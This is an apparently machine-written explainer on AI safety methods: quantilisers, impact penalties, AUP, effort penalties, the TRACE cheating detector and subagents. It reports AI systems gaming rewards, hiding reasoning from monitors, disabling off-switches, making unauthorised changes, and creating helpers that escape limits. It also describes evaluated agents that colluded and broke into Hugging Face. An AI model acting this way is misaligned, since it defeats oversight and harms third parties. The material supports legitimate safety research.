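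A trusted distribution based on people can also stop the agent from being retargetable. If trusted players run into the ghost 98% of the time, a 50% quantiliser reaches a fruit at most 4% of the time, whatever its goal. The protection comes from the trusted distribution rather than from randomness alone, since a quantiliser that starts from an even distribution also chooses at random but still favours survival. The protection weakens as the builder lowers q to get more optimisation. With q at 2%, the same agent always reaches a fruit if its goal ranks both fruits above the ghost.

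## Penalising change to the world and setting the strength of the penalty

A plan can do great harm even if it is short, easy to find and ordinary. An AI in charge of a dam would think at once of the five-word plan "Open all the sluice gates". Human operators do this in some floods, but at the wrong time it could submerge a town. Penalties on computation, length and unusual behaviour may all miss this danger, because none of them depends on the plan's effects.

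An impact penalty lowers the AI's score according to how much its plan changes the world compared with a baseline. In the paperclip example, plan D is quick to find and short to write, but its impact is 1,000 times that of the honest order.

### A limited score and an unlimited penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein give the AI this objective:

**U = u − μR**

Here u is the score for the task, R is the impact penalty and μ is the weight of the penalty.

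The score, u, needs an upper limit. Suppose every paperclip adds 1 to u, and taking over the world's factories has a weighted penalty of a billion. An AI that could then make a trillion paperclips would take over the factories despite the penalty. But if u runs from 0 to 1, and doing nothing scores zero with no penalty, the AI never picks a plan with a weighted penalty above 1. Armstrong's earlier post *The mathematics of reduced impact* uses a score that rises with each paperclip up to 1,000 and then stays level. Armstrong and Levinstein add that a score near the maximum should be fairly easy to reach.

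The penalty R has no upper limit, which causes trouble with tiny probabilities. If a vast change has a penalty of 10^20, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it still adds 100 million to the expected penalty. The AI might then devote all its effort to making that chance smaller. To avoid this, the penalty must not grow faster than the changes become unlikely.

### The world used for comparison

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which the attempt to switch the AI on failed. To make this precise, they send the "on" signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI compares the futures it expects if the signal arrives with those it expects if the gas blocks it. They would also seal the AI in a box so that nobody outside can tell whether it is running. This is meant to stop the AI's mere existence from changing anything, leaving the penalty to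 restrain what it does.

This baseline encourages the AI to undo its own good work. An AI that cures cancer could reduce its impact by killing as many people as the cure saves, which would return the death rate to its baseline. The baseline also has a practical problem, because people whose AI fails to start will probably try again, so the comparison world may soon contain the same AI.

Using the starting state as the baseline is simpler, but it penalises the AI for every later change, including changes the AI didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. The AI could therefore reduce the penalty by stopping the clock, or by stopping people from going about their business.

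A third option is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, given the current state of the world. Once the AI has cured a patient, doing nothing leaves her well, so the AI has no reason to reverse the cure. Naiff and Goel describe how this fails for a self-driving car entering a bend. If the car does nothing, it crashes, so crashing counts as no impact and steering safely counts as a large impact.

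Sometimes an AI should undo what it did. A robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it afterwards, but it has no reason to if the penalty only compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Naiff and Goel suggest choosing actions for a limited period and comparing the whole period with inaction. The robot would then close the door, but it would have no incentive to reverse something it did years ago that people may have come to rely on.

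### Features and traces

The builder also has to decide which differences count. No two possible futures match atom for atom, so by that standard every action changes everything. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each future by the values of millions or billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a complete set of values and X is the event that the AI is on, the penalty is:

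**R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|**

The features don't have to matter in themselves. The hope is that they are so many and varied that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of them.

Taken literally, the formula hardly penalises anything. Suppose there are only 1,000 features, each independently as likely to be high as low. Any complete set of values then has a probability of 2^−1000. An AI that took control of half the features and fixed their values would raise the probability of a set to at most 2^−500, a difference of about 3 × 10^−151. Comparing the features one at a time works better here, because the probabilities for 500 of them would each differ by 0.5. Armstrong and Levinstein do say that "softer" versions of the maximum could work as well.

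Critics of Armstrong's earlier post raised a more basic problem. They expected a powerful AI to use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its accidental effects and keep the features at their baseline values. One imagined an AI that only answers questions. Its answer makes someone sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

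A defender replied that the penalty depends only on what the AI can predict. Suppose that switching the AI on will move next year's hurricane, but the AI can't tell where. Each of 100 towns has a 1% chance of being hit whether or not the AI is switched on, so the penalty is zero. The defender added that with a bounded score the AI can always do nothing, and that a suitable penalty would make massive nanotechnology a worse choice than doing nothing.

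This is a good answer as long as the AI can't trace the sneeze to the hurricane. If it could, it would find that almost everything it did had enormous effects, even sitting still with its circuits running. So the penalty might work in tests but fail later, when the AI's predictions had improved. Relying on predictions also lets some harm through. For example, a poison that will kill one unknown person in a city of a million raises each resident's risk by only one in a million.

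Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures is how easily an observer could tell, perhaps 50 years later, whether the AI had ever run. They compare a low-impact AI to a nineteenth-century Londoner who has left no record of any kind. An ideal observer receives a random sample of all the data in the future world, and the measure is the share of the data it needs before one answer becomes ten times as likely as the other. An AI that took over the world would leave traces everywhere, so a small sample would be enough. (As written, the measure rises as the AI becomes harder to detect, so a builder would have to reverse it before using it as a penalty.)

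A penalty based on the traces an AI leaves gives it an incentive to hide its effects. It could lower the penalty by destroying records, or by letting a patient die when her doctors expected, since her recovery would leave decades of evidence that something intervened.

The KL divergence works for keeping an AI close to a trusted agent, but it fails here because the AI is certainly on in one set of futures and certainly off in the other, which makes the divergence infinite. Armstrong and Levinstein consider comparing only the general shape of the two sets, such as their averages and spread. They acknowledge that an AI might produce a future with the right shape that still served only its own goal.

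All these measures also depend on the AI's own estimates. If the builder defines the penalty as the output of a particular component, the AI can reduce the penalty by altering that component. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that an AI committed to low impact should preserve that commitment when it changes itself, but they don't find the argument fully reassuring.

### Keeping states within reach

Later researchers measured what the AI could still do after acting. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises the AI for making states of the world harder to reach. Its penalty is:

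**average over all states s of max(reach from baseline to s − reach from present to s, 0)**

Reach is 1 for the state the agent is in, falls as the number of steps needed to get to a state increases, and is 0 for a state the agent can never get to.

A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline state. After one irreversible action, further damage would add nothing to this penalty, so it would be the same for breaking one vase as for breaking ten. Averaging the loss of reachability over all states partly corrects this. Ten vases, each whole or broken, have 1,024 possible arrangements. If we ignore the number of steps needed to reach each arrangement, breaking one vase puts 512 of them out of reach, and breaking all ten puts 1,023 out of reach. The first vase broken still accounts for about half of the total penalty, and the tenth for almost none of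 it.

Relative reachability also penalises an AI only for losing options. An AI that stops people from switching it off keeps its options open, so it receives no penalty.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which tracks a robot's ability to pursue different goals instead of tracking states. They reasoned that designers may give a robot the wrong goal, and that before they correct it, the robot may break equipment it needs for the right one. If the robot stays able to pursue a wide range of goals, it will probably stay able to pursue the correct one, even if nobody yet knows what that is.

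The builder supplies some extra goals, which can be random. If r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, the agent maximises:

**r(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)**

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to achieve on extra goal i after taking action a, ∅ is doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The division stops the penalty from depending on the units the builder uses to measure the goals.

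Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are three extra goals and the agent could achieve 10 on each if it did nothing. Breaking a vase changes these values to 4, 10 and 9. The differences add up to 7, which is 23% of the original total of 30, and multiplying by a λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.16. Seizing a workshop instead changes the original values to 30, 25 and 18, which gives a penalty of about 0.96. The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes much better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from resisting correction.

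Turner and his co-authors tested the method in five gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. The agents had to avoid permanently trapping a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt that would destroy it, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The agents' rewards did not account for any of these side effects. In the off-switch world, the agent can't reach its goal without disabling the switch, so the best result is for it to leave the task undone.

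| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, baseline is the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, baseline is never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
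| AUP, without planning ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

Each agent's failure matched the weakness of its design. The agent that compared the world with its starting state blocked the pallet. The agent that compared the world with how it would have been had the agent never acted rescued the vase, collected its reward, and then put the vase back where it would be destroyed.

The last row shows that even the full formula can miss a delayed effect. The agent compares disabling the switch with waiting one step. But the formula assumes that after waiting, the agent could still do whatever was best for each extra goal, including disabling the switch. With the experiment's settings, this assumption shrinks the penalty for a goal of staying on from about 250 to 1, before scaling. The successful agent looked nine steps ahead. It compared disabling the switch and then waiting with waiting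 throughout, which ends with the agent being switched off.

The default number of random extra goals was 30, but five were enough in the experiment with the crate. This supports the idea that an agent able to pursue one goal tends to be able to pursue others, at least in worlds this small. The result doesn't show that tracking goals is better than tracking states. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it uses the same baseline and counts gains. AUP has a practical advantage because relative reachability requires a calculation for every pair of states.

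*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports that the method also works in larger environments based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. The method added little computation and didn't reduce performance on the task. However, Turner says he has no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

### Penalties for language-model agents

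According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), impact measures apply mainly to simple settings such as gridworlds, because the measures require the agent to observe the state of the world. An agent that works with email, websites and company databases never sees the whole state, and nobody can calculate how well it could achieve 30 random goals.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, get round this by replacing the extra goals with overseers, which can be smaller language models. Each overseer i gives a proposed action a score qᵢ(a), and the agent picks the action with the highest value of:

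**U(a) − λ × Σ|qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|**

Here U(a) is the agent's own score for the action, and a₀ is a cautious default. The penalty depends on how much the overseers' scores change, so it also applies to an action they all think is better than the default.

The method adjusts λ after every step. With a target rate of 5% and the step size from one of the experiments, an avoidable violation raises λ by 0.095 and a clean step lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 clean steps to cancel one violation, which keeps the long-run rate at or below one in 20. Overman and Bayati prove this for any sequence of situations, but they assume that the default never does harm and that, for every other action, at least one overseer gives a different score from the one it gives the default. If every overseer gives a harmful action the same score as the default, no value of λ will prevent that action.

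They tested the method on text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which records unethical acts such as theft and betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 served as overseers. In one game, the unrestrained player had an avoidable violation rate of 21.5% and an average reward of 54.0. With a 10% target, the rate fell to 10.9% and the reward to 49.0. Always taking the action with the fewest violations earned 35.0. In a separate coding test, the researchers sometimes told the agent to sabotage its work. The sabotage rate also stayed close to the target, but the agent solved fewer problems.

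These are the best results so far for an AUP-style penalty on language models, but the penalty relies on judgments about right and wrong, and part of AUP's appeal was that its random goals didn't require any. Each overseer in the games had an ethical subject, such as honesty or fairness, and the default was the action with the fewest violations.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes a penalty for agents that do each other favours at the expense of an absent team. The penalty reduced the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the overall share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. The penalty applied to harm that the researchers had already identified, which is easier than penalising change in general.

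Other recent work focuses on whether the user authorised a change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of the changes the user had authorised. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. When the request was ambiguous, for example because the same person had sent two emails with the same subject, the models acted without asking 38.8% of the time, although they had been instructed to ask.

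This benchmark doesn't measure distance from a baseline. Forwarding the wrong email breaks the rules but barely changes the world, while following an authorised instruction to delete an archive might change it a great deal. Reversibility also has a rough counterpart in safeguards for tool use. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a common standard for connecting models to software that lets providers label their tools read-only or destructive. The labels are advisory, but the paper also mentions a system that blocks hard-to-reverse actions.

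### How strong should the penalty be?

Overman and Bayati let λ fall as long as nothing goes wrong. They acknowledge that this is less suitable for very rare catastrophes, because the method learns from violations and a catastrophe may leave no one to learn from it.

One way to set the strength of the penalty is to start with it so strong that the AI does nothing, then weaken it until the AI produces a useful plan. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe. The builder might weaken the penalty a million times without result, and the next step might then allow a disaster, with no setting in between that gives a useful plan. There may be no safe setting, because the news that an AI had done anything could influence economic policy or the future of AI research. They therefore look for other ways to get large benefits from low-impact AIs.

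Turner has worked out conditions under which the procedure avoids disaster on the first try. Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1, doing nothing has no impact, and every catastrophe has an impact of at least I_c. Suppose also that there are reasonable plans with scores from u_low to u_high, and that none of them has an impact above I_r. Two things then follow:

- While μ is above 1/I_c, every catastrophe has a weighted penalty above 1, so the AI would rather do nothing.
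- Once μ is below (u_high − u_low)/I_r, the best reasonable plan beats every plan that scores less than u_low.

Between these two values, the AI picks a plan that is good enough and isn't a catastrophe. The upper end of this range divided by the lower end is:

**(I_c / I_r) × (u_high − u_low)**

If catastrophes have at least ten times the impact of reasonable plans, and the scores of reasonable plans differ by 0.3, the upper end of the range for μ is at least three times the lower end, so a builder who halves μ at each attempt can't skip over it. The guarantee disappears if catastrophes have less than about 3.3 times the impact of reasonable plans, which could easily happen with an ambitious task such as reorganising a country's electricity supply.

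The builder also has to start above the range, but can't tell from the ratio where the range is. Turner warns against starting at 1 just because it seems modest. It is safer to set μ so that making a single paperclip has a weighted penalty of 1, because any plan with more impact than that then scores lower than doing nothing.

A hard cap on impact leaves less room for error than a penalty, because a capped AI will use its whole allowance for even the smallest improvement in its score. Under a penalty, it will increase its impact only when its score improves by more than the penalty grows. Either way, Turner's result depends on a measure that assigns a high impact to every catastrophe, including those nobody has imagined. He concedes that the argument for the size of the gap will still be informal.

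### Would any measure prefer the honest order?

In the paperclip example, if the score is the chance of success, the AI starts to prefer plan A, the honest order, to doing nothing once μ falls below 0.93. It switches to B when μ falls below about 0.0024, because the extra certainty from guards and counting machines is then worth their impact. The upper limit of the safe range is therefore nearly 400 times the lower limit. The AI never picks C or D, because C has a lower chance of success and more impact than A, and D has the same disadvantages compared with B.

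But the impacts in the example, 1 for the honest order and 4 for the fraud, were assumed. A real measure would have to rank the fraud as higher-impact, and it isn't clear that any of the general measures would. In both plans, the same van brings the same 101 boxes to the same office, and the only immediate difference is whose bank balance falls.

If the measured features include bank balances, each plan reduces one balance by the same amount. If they also include complaints to banks and police reports, these would count against C, but only if the stranger notices. A measure of traces has the same weakness. Measuring reachability doesn't help much either, since the company and the stranger could both get a refund.

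An AI using AUP might even prefer plan C, the fraud, because plan A spends company money that the AI could have used for other goals, while plan C leaves that money untouched. If the AI counts the stranger's money as money it could have spent anyway, the two plans are about equal under AUP.

A list of authorised changes distinguishes them immediately, because nobody gave the AI permission to use the stranger's account. But someone has to write that list, and an impact penalty was meant to avoid the need for one. The penalty is more useful against B and D, where the physical differences are large, though in D only if it covers whatever the unrestricted AI does.

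### Is there a neutral way to measure change?

The trouble with plans A and C illustrates a general objection, that the distance between two worlds depends on what the person measuring it cares about. Naiff and Goel give an extreme example in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets in a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison.

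The same difficulty arises with the effects of success. If an AI cures cancer, patients notice that they feel better, hospitals lose income and the population grows. If the cure is a self-replicating microbe, it may also spread through the whole biosphere. All of these effects follow from completing the task, but people would accept the first three and not the last. To tell them apart, an impact measure seems to need the knowledge of human values that impact penalties were meant to avoid needing.

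Armstrong and Levinstein argue that the builder doesn't have to define each feature perfectly, as long as there are enough of them to constrain the AI. But the builder must choose them carefully and leave out any that depend too directly on whether the AI is on, such as its electricity use. A long list of features could plausibly stop an AI from taking over the world, because a takeover would disturb almost any varied set of them. It is much less likely to prevent smaller harms. Nobody could tell from a billion readings of air pressure whether anyone had lost their freedom, and every feature added to the list can also increase the penalty for harmless changes.

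AUP worked in the gridworlds with random goals, without anyone telling the agent what mattered. But the gridworlds' designers had already decided what mattered by including a vase, a crate and a person and leaving out everything else. In a detailed model of the real world, most random goals would concern arrangements of dust and air. For more complex settings, Turner and colleagues suggest using a small number of goals related to the task, but choosing those goals requires the builder's judgement.

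A more modest reply is that the measure needs some information about values, but far less than a friendly AI would need. The builder can give some states or goals more weight than others. Naiff and Goel accept that a useful measure must specify which parts of the world are relevant to people. It doesn't have to specify how those parts should be. To distinguish the honest order from the fraud, for example, the builder must tell the AI that taking money without the owner's consent counts as a large change, but doesn't need a theory of how wealth should be distributed.

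## Checking whether the loophole is the cheapest plan

Cheating often takes less effort than doing the work, as with the small fraud in plan C. Any penalty on effort, whether on computation or length, can then favour cheating, because it applies at the same rate to honest and dishonest work.

### Cheap and costly loopholes

Suppose the honest solution takes an amount of effort h, a loophole takes c, and the AI is charged λ per unit of effort. If both pass the test, the charge changes the loophole's advantage over the honest solution by:

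**λ(h − c)**

A penalty on effort pushes the AI towards cheating when the loophole takes less effort than the honest solution, and a higher penalty pushes it harder. When the loophole takes more effort, the penalty pushes the AI away from it.

Developers already train language models with charges like this. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often at great length, and *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes length penalties as a primary way to make them more efficient. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common form. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns:

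**1 − γ × (number of tokens)**

Here is what that does with γ at 0.0001 and some invented answers:

| Answer | Tokens | Reward without the charge | Reward with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a leaked answer | 200 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Solves the problem | 4,000 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Tricks the checker after a long search | 8,000 | 1 | 0.20 |

A model that can solve the problem gains nothing by copying unless the penalty is applied, in which case copying scores 0.38 more than solving. The penalty does discourage elaborate cheating, because it makes the long search score 0.40 less than the honest solution.

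Length penalties suit loopholes that a model exploits by writing too much. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes an emotion-recognition model whose scoring method ignored synonyms, so each extra emotion word gave it another chance to match the right answer. The model learned to produce long lists, so its developers penalised the extra words. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), when a model was trained without a length penalty, its answers quickly grew longer, apparently because the reward favoured long responses, while its reasoning hardly changed in length. Answers and reasoning both grew at a reasonable rate when training included the penalty.

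*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models impossible versions of programming tasks, which they can pass only by cheating. It found that models cheated more often when the original task was easier. One might expect more cheating on harder tasks, because they take more effort to solve honestly, while copying a leaked answer takes the same effort on any task. One possible reason for the result is that an agent working on a large program has to understand it before it can cheat, so using the loophole also takes more effort on harder tasks.

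### Measuring effort by cutting the reasoning short

If cheating takes less effort than honest work, low effort can give it away. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, built a detector called TRACE on this idea. They planted four loopholes in mathematics and programming tasks:

- Some mathematics questions began with the correct answer, disguised as a problem number.
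- In another version of the mathematics tasks, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.
- Some programming questions included the solution, with an instruction not to use it and to admit to cheating if the model did.
- In another version of the programming tasks, the checker passed any program containing the keyword "else".

They then trained small language models on these tasks until the models exploited the loopholes, and trained others on clean versions for comparison. To find out which answers depended on cheating, they either replaced the planted answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed, or regraded its work with a proper checker.

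The written reasoning often concealed the cheating. One question asked how many carrots a horse could earn by moving around a chessboard. The model worked out an answer of 2, then switched to 0, the answer planted in the question, and made up a justification. Another model worked out that the answer was 22 and submitted −22.

TRACE cuts off the model's reasoning at several points and makes the model answer immediately each time. For mathematics problems, Wang and colleagues took five answers at each cut and recorded the share that earned the reward. For programming problems, they recorded the share of tests the program passed, or full marks if it exploited the keyword. They plotted the reward against the percentage of the reasoning the model had been allowed to use, and the TRACE score is the area under that curve.

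For example, suppose an honest model earns an average reward of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.275. A model that copies the answer might earn 0.8 before it has written anything and 1 at every later cut, which gives an area of 0.975. These numbers are invented, but the researchers did find that cheating models could earn the reward early, while honest models needed most of their reasoning. An answer counts as cheating if its area is above the average for the same model before training.

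The researchers compared TRACE with a monitor, a larger language model that read the reasoning and judged whether it showed cheating. They used the F1 score, which is 1 when a detector catches every cheating answer and raises no false alarms. For a small model trained on tasks that all had a planted answer, the approximate results were:

| Task | TRACE | Monitor reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
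| Mathematics, answer disguised as a problem number | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Programming, solution included in the question | 0.6 | below 0.1 |

TRACE also did better than the monitor when only some of the training tasks had a loophole. Its score quickly rose above 0.8 when about a quarter of the mathematics questions had planted answers, or when half of them had a faulty checker. The monitor did worse as the models it checked became stronger, because they wrote more convincing reasoning. TRACE doesn't need a monitor more capable than the model it is testing.

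A builder can also use TRACE to find loopholes nobody knew about. Wang and colleagues sorted answers into two groups by their TRACE scores and asked a language model to compare the groups. The model identified the disguised problem numbers, but it failed to do so when the groups were based on the monitor's judgments instead.

All of these loopholes were planted and simple, and real ones may be harder to detect. TRACE also assumes that the model wasn't cheating before training. It doesn't suit questions that a model can answer without reasoning, such as multiple-choice questions where it can guess. It also can't test a model that writes no reasoning. The smallest model trained with the "else" loophole stopped writing any, so neither TRACE nor the monitor could test it.

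### What a charge on length misses

Reasoning length didn't distinguish cheating models from honest ones, since it changed in much the same way in both during training. The KL divergence from the starting model also rose similarly in both. A length penalty would have depended on how much the models wrote rather than how much effort the task took, so it would have been about the same for models that solved the problems and models that copied the answers.

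If the builder does penalise length, a model that already has the answer can use fewer tokens by leaving out the fake working. The penalty would then make cheating more rewarding but also easier to notice. The TRACE experiments didn't test this.

Penalising an agent for reasoning can also shift its effort elsewhere. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared settings that let users choose how much a model reasons. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna could solve at every setting, turning reasoning off raised the average number of model calls from 5.4 at low effort to 21.5. The total cost was 4.58 times as high because the agent took more steps and reread its growing history at each one, though a builder who penalised only reasoning would have recorded a saving.

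Very low effort is still a useful warning sign, though it doesn't prove that an answer is dishonest. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a model rewarded only for the right label cut its explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some had almost no content. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model whose output shrank to nine tokens while its reward recovered to its earlier level. Both papers call this reward hacking, but the second model seems to have predicted about as well as before, so it was cheating only in the sense that its developers also wanted reasoning.

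The builder should probably keep TRACE scores out of the AI's objective. Wang's group expects that a model penalised for high scores would learn to cheat in ways that appear only when it is allowed its full reasoning. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, TRACE would stop detecting the cheating.

Making a loophole harder to exploit helps somewhat. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced a planted answer such as 12 with a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3, and made some of the calculations up to three steps long. With the plain answer, the model earned nearly the maximum reward after a few training steps. With the calculations, it took longer but eventually reached about the same reward, because the arithmetic was still easier than the real problem. The model also had to write out the calculation, which made the cheating visible enough for the largest monitor to catch.

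### Does more reasoning lead to more cheating?

Most of the evidence shows models cheating less when told to reason less, which suggests that cheating is not always the easy option. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models eight kinds of task with opportunities to cheat. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer service agent could get better ratings by withholding the feedback link from angry customers.

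The researchers tested six models at low and high reasoning effort. All six cheated more at high effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. However, the two Claude models cheated at least as much with reasoning turned off as at any other setting. Results also varied by task. With more reasoning, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. These findings suggest that reasoning sometimes leads a model to cheat and sometimes stops it from cheating on impulse, both of which the researchers had considered possible before the experiment.

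Sun and colleagues found a much larger effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. They used SWE-Bench Pro, a test in which agents repair real software. In the original version, agents could find the official repair in the project's history, and the model read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra-high effort. Its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. All eight models in the study solved fewer tasks at their highest effort under these restrictions. The researchers ran each task only once per setting, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a rise from 16% to 75% is unlikely to be noise.

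The software company Cursor also found that such shortcuts are common. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, had looked up the repair in 63% of its successes on the same benchmark. The figure covers only that setting, so it can't show whether reasoning less would have reduced the cheating.

These results seem to conflict with the TRACE experiments, where cheating was the low-effort option. One explanation is that finding a loophole can take more effort than using it. Copying a known repair is easy, but the agent first has to think to search the history or the internet for one, and then find it. A low-effort agent may start writing its own repair without looking. In the TRACE experiments, the models found the loophole during training and could then use it on every later question with almost no search. A penalty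 on later computation therefore discourages only the search for new loopholes.

There is some reason to think that a low effort setting works in practice like a stronger penalty. According to Sun's group, developers who have disclosed how they create effort settings mostly use rewards that depend on length. The developers of the model Kimi K3 penalise it for exceeding a token budget, and those of another model, Inkling, penalise it for each token. But choosing a lower setting after training is not the same as training a model under a stronger penalty, and some developers haven't disclosed their methods.

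None of these experiments isolates the effect of the penalty on cheating. That would require training copies of the same model on the same tasks, with both lightly and heavily penalised loopholes, and changing only the penalty between copies. The comparison in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* comes closest, but its loophole was length itself. It therefore shows that a length penalty can stop padding, but not how the penalty affects a model that can copy the answer.

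Sun's group also tested something close to Houshalter's simplest way of building a weak genie, increasing the computing power until a copy succeeds. They ran each task at the lowest reasoning effort and repeated it at the highest only if the result failed an outside check. For every model on every benchmark, this did at least as well as always using the highest effort, though it had the advantage of a second attempt. Many tasks never reached the setting at which GPT-5.6 Sol most often looked up answers. But the method stops at the first result that passes the check, so it would immediately accept a passing loophole found at the lowest effort.

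### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and they warn that these agents were often unreliable.

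The evaluation tested hacking skills. Each agent had to use a particular flaw to break into a practice target and bring back a piece of data as proof. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task and began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, although their reasoning shows they recognised it was outside their task. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation scored them.

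Within hours, agents had found an easy loophole, a way to produce the proof without breaking into the target. Submitting that proof would have earned full marks. But they had read the benchmark's paper and wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the proof, so they spent days trying to make it look legitimate, which led to the attack.

A penalty on effort might have discouraged those days of work, but Houshalter's version wouldn't have done so reliably, because it gives the AI no reason to give up and the AI can pass an impossible task only by cheating. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) similarly conjectures that models trained with rewards for correct final answers learn to guess and check because doing so always earns more reward than giving up.

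The penalty for each hour of work has more effect if the AI can report failure. Suppose success is worth 1, giving up is worth 0 and each hour of work subtracts 0.02. An honest task that takes five hours is worth doing, but three days of searching for a way to cheat would subtract 1.44, more than success is worth, so giving up would be better. An explicit option to give up also helps in practice. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models a set of tasks, one of which had no description. When the instructions told the models to skip any task they couldn't solve, the rate of invented answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok, where it was 7%. A similar option worked less well on programming tasks with a faulty test.

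If the agents had known that nobody would check how they got the proof, a penalty on effort would have favoured submitting it at once. OpenAI would have had a false score, but the agents would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face. Closing the easy loophole, or convincing the agents that it was closed, left them looking for harder ones. A builder who closes easy loopholes therefore needs a penalty on effort more, and the penalty works better because the remaining loopholes take more effort to exploit.

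A hard limit on running time might have had the same effect. OpenAI had given some agents budgets large enough to run for days. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time. The investigators don't know why. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply, though the agents' failure to find anything useful about the scorer probably also contributed.

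Cooperation would have weakened any penalty applied to each agent separately. With the same invented numbers, a lone agent would incur a penalty of 140 for a project that takes 7,000 hours. If 700 agents shared the work, each would incur a penalty of only 0.2 and could gain a success worth 1. To prevent this, the builder would have to penalise every agent for the work that others do on its behalf. Even that relies on each agent caring mainly about its own score. METR found that some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results might help the other agents.

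## Checking whether the plan creates a helper that escapes the penalty

A group of agents can reduce a penalty on effort by sharing the work. An AI working alone can do the same by creating another agent. In *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, Houshalter worries about a failure in which the AI submits a slightly modified copy of its own source code as its plan. The copy has no resource constraint, so it can search indefinitely for the best way to get 10,080 paperclips.

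Such a copy is a helper, a second agent that the AI creates or calls on and that the AI's penalty does not cover. Most of the literature calls it a subagent. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest search takes a trillion operations, while editing the code takes a million and the copy then uses a thousand trillion. Total computation is a thousand times that of the honest search, but the AI's penalty falls by a factor of a million.

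### Why every penalty in the family is exposed

Armstrong's *The subagent problem is really hard* describes the problem in general terms. An AI told to achieve X within some limit on computer cycles or energy can create a helper that pursues X without that limit. An AI sealed in a box and allowed only to answer questions can stay there and arrange for an unboxed copy to be made. An off-switch also achieves little once the original AI's helpers are at work.

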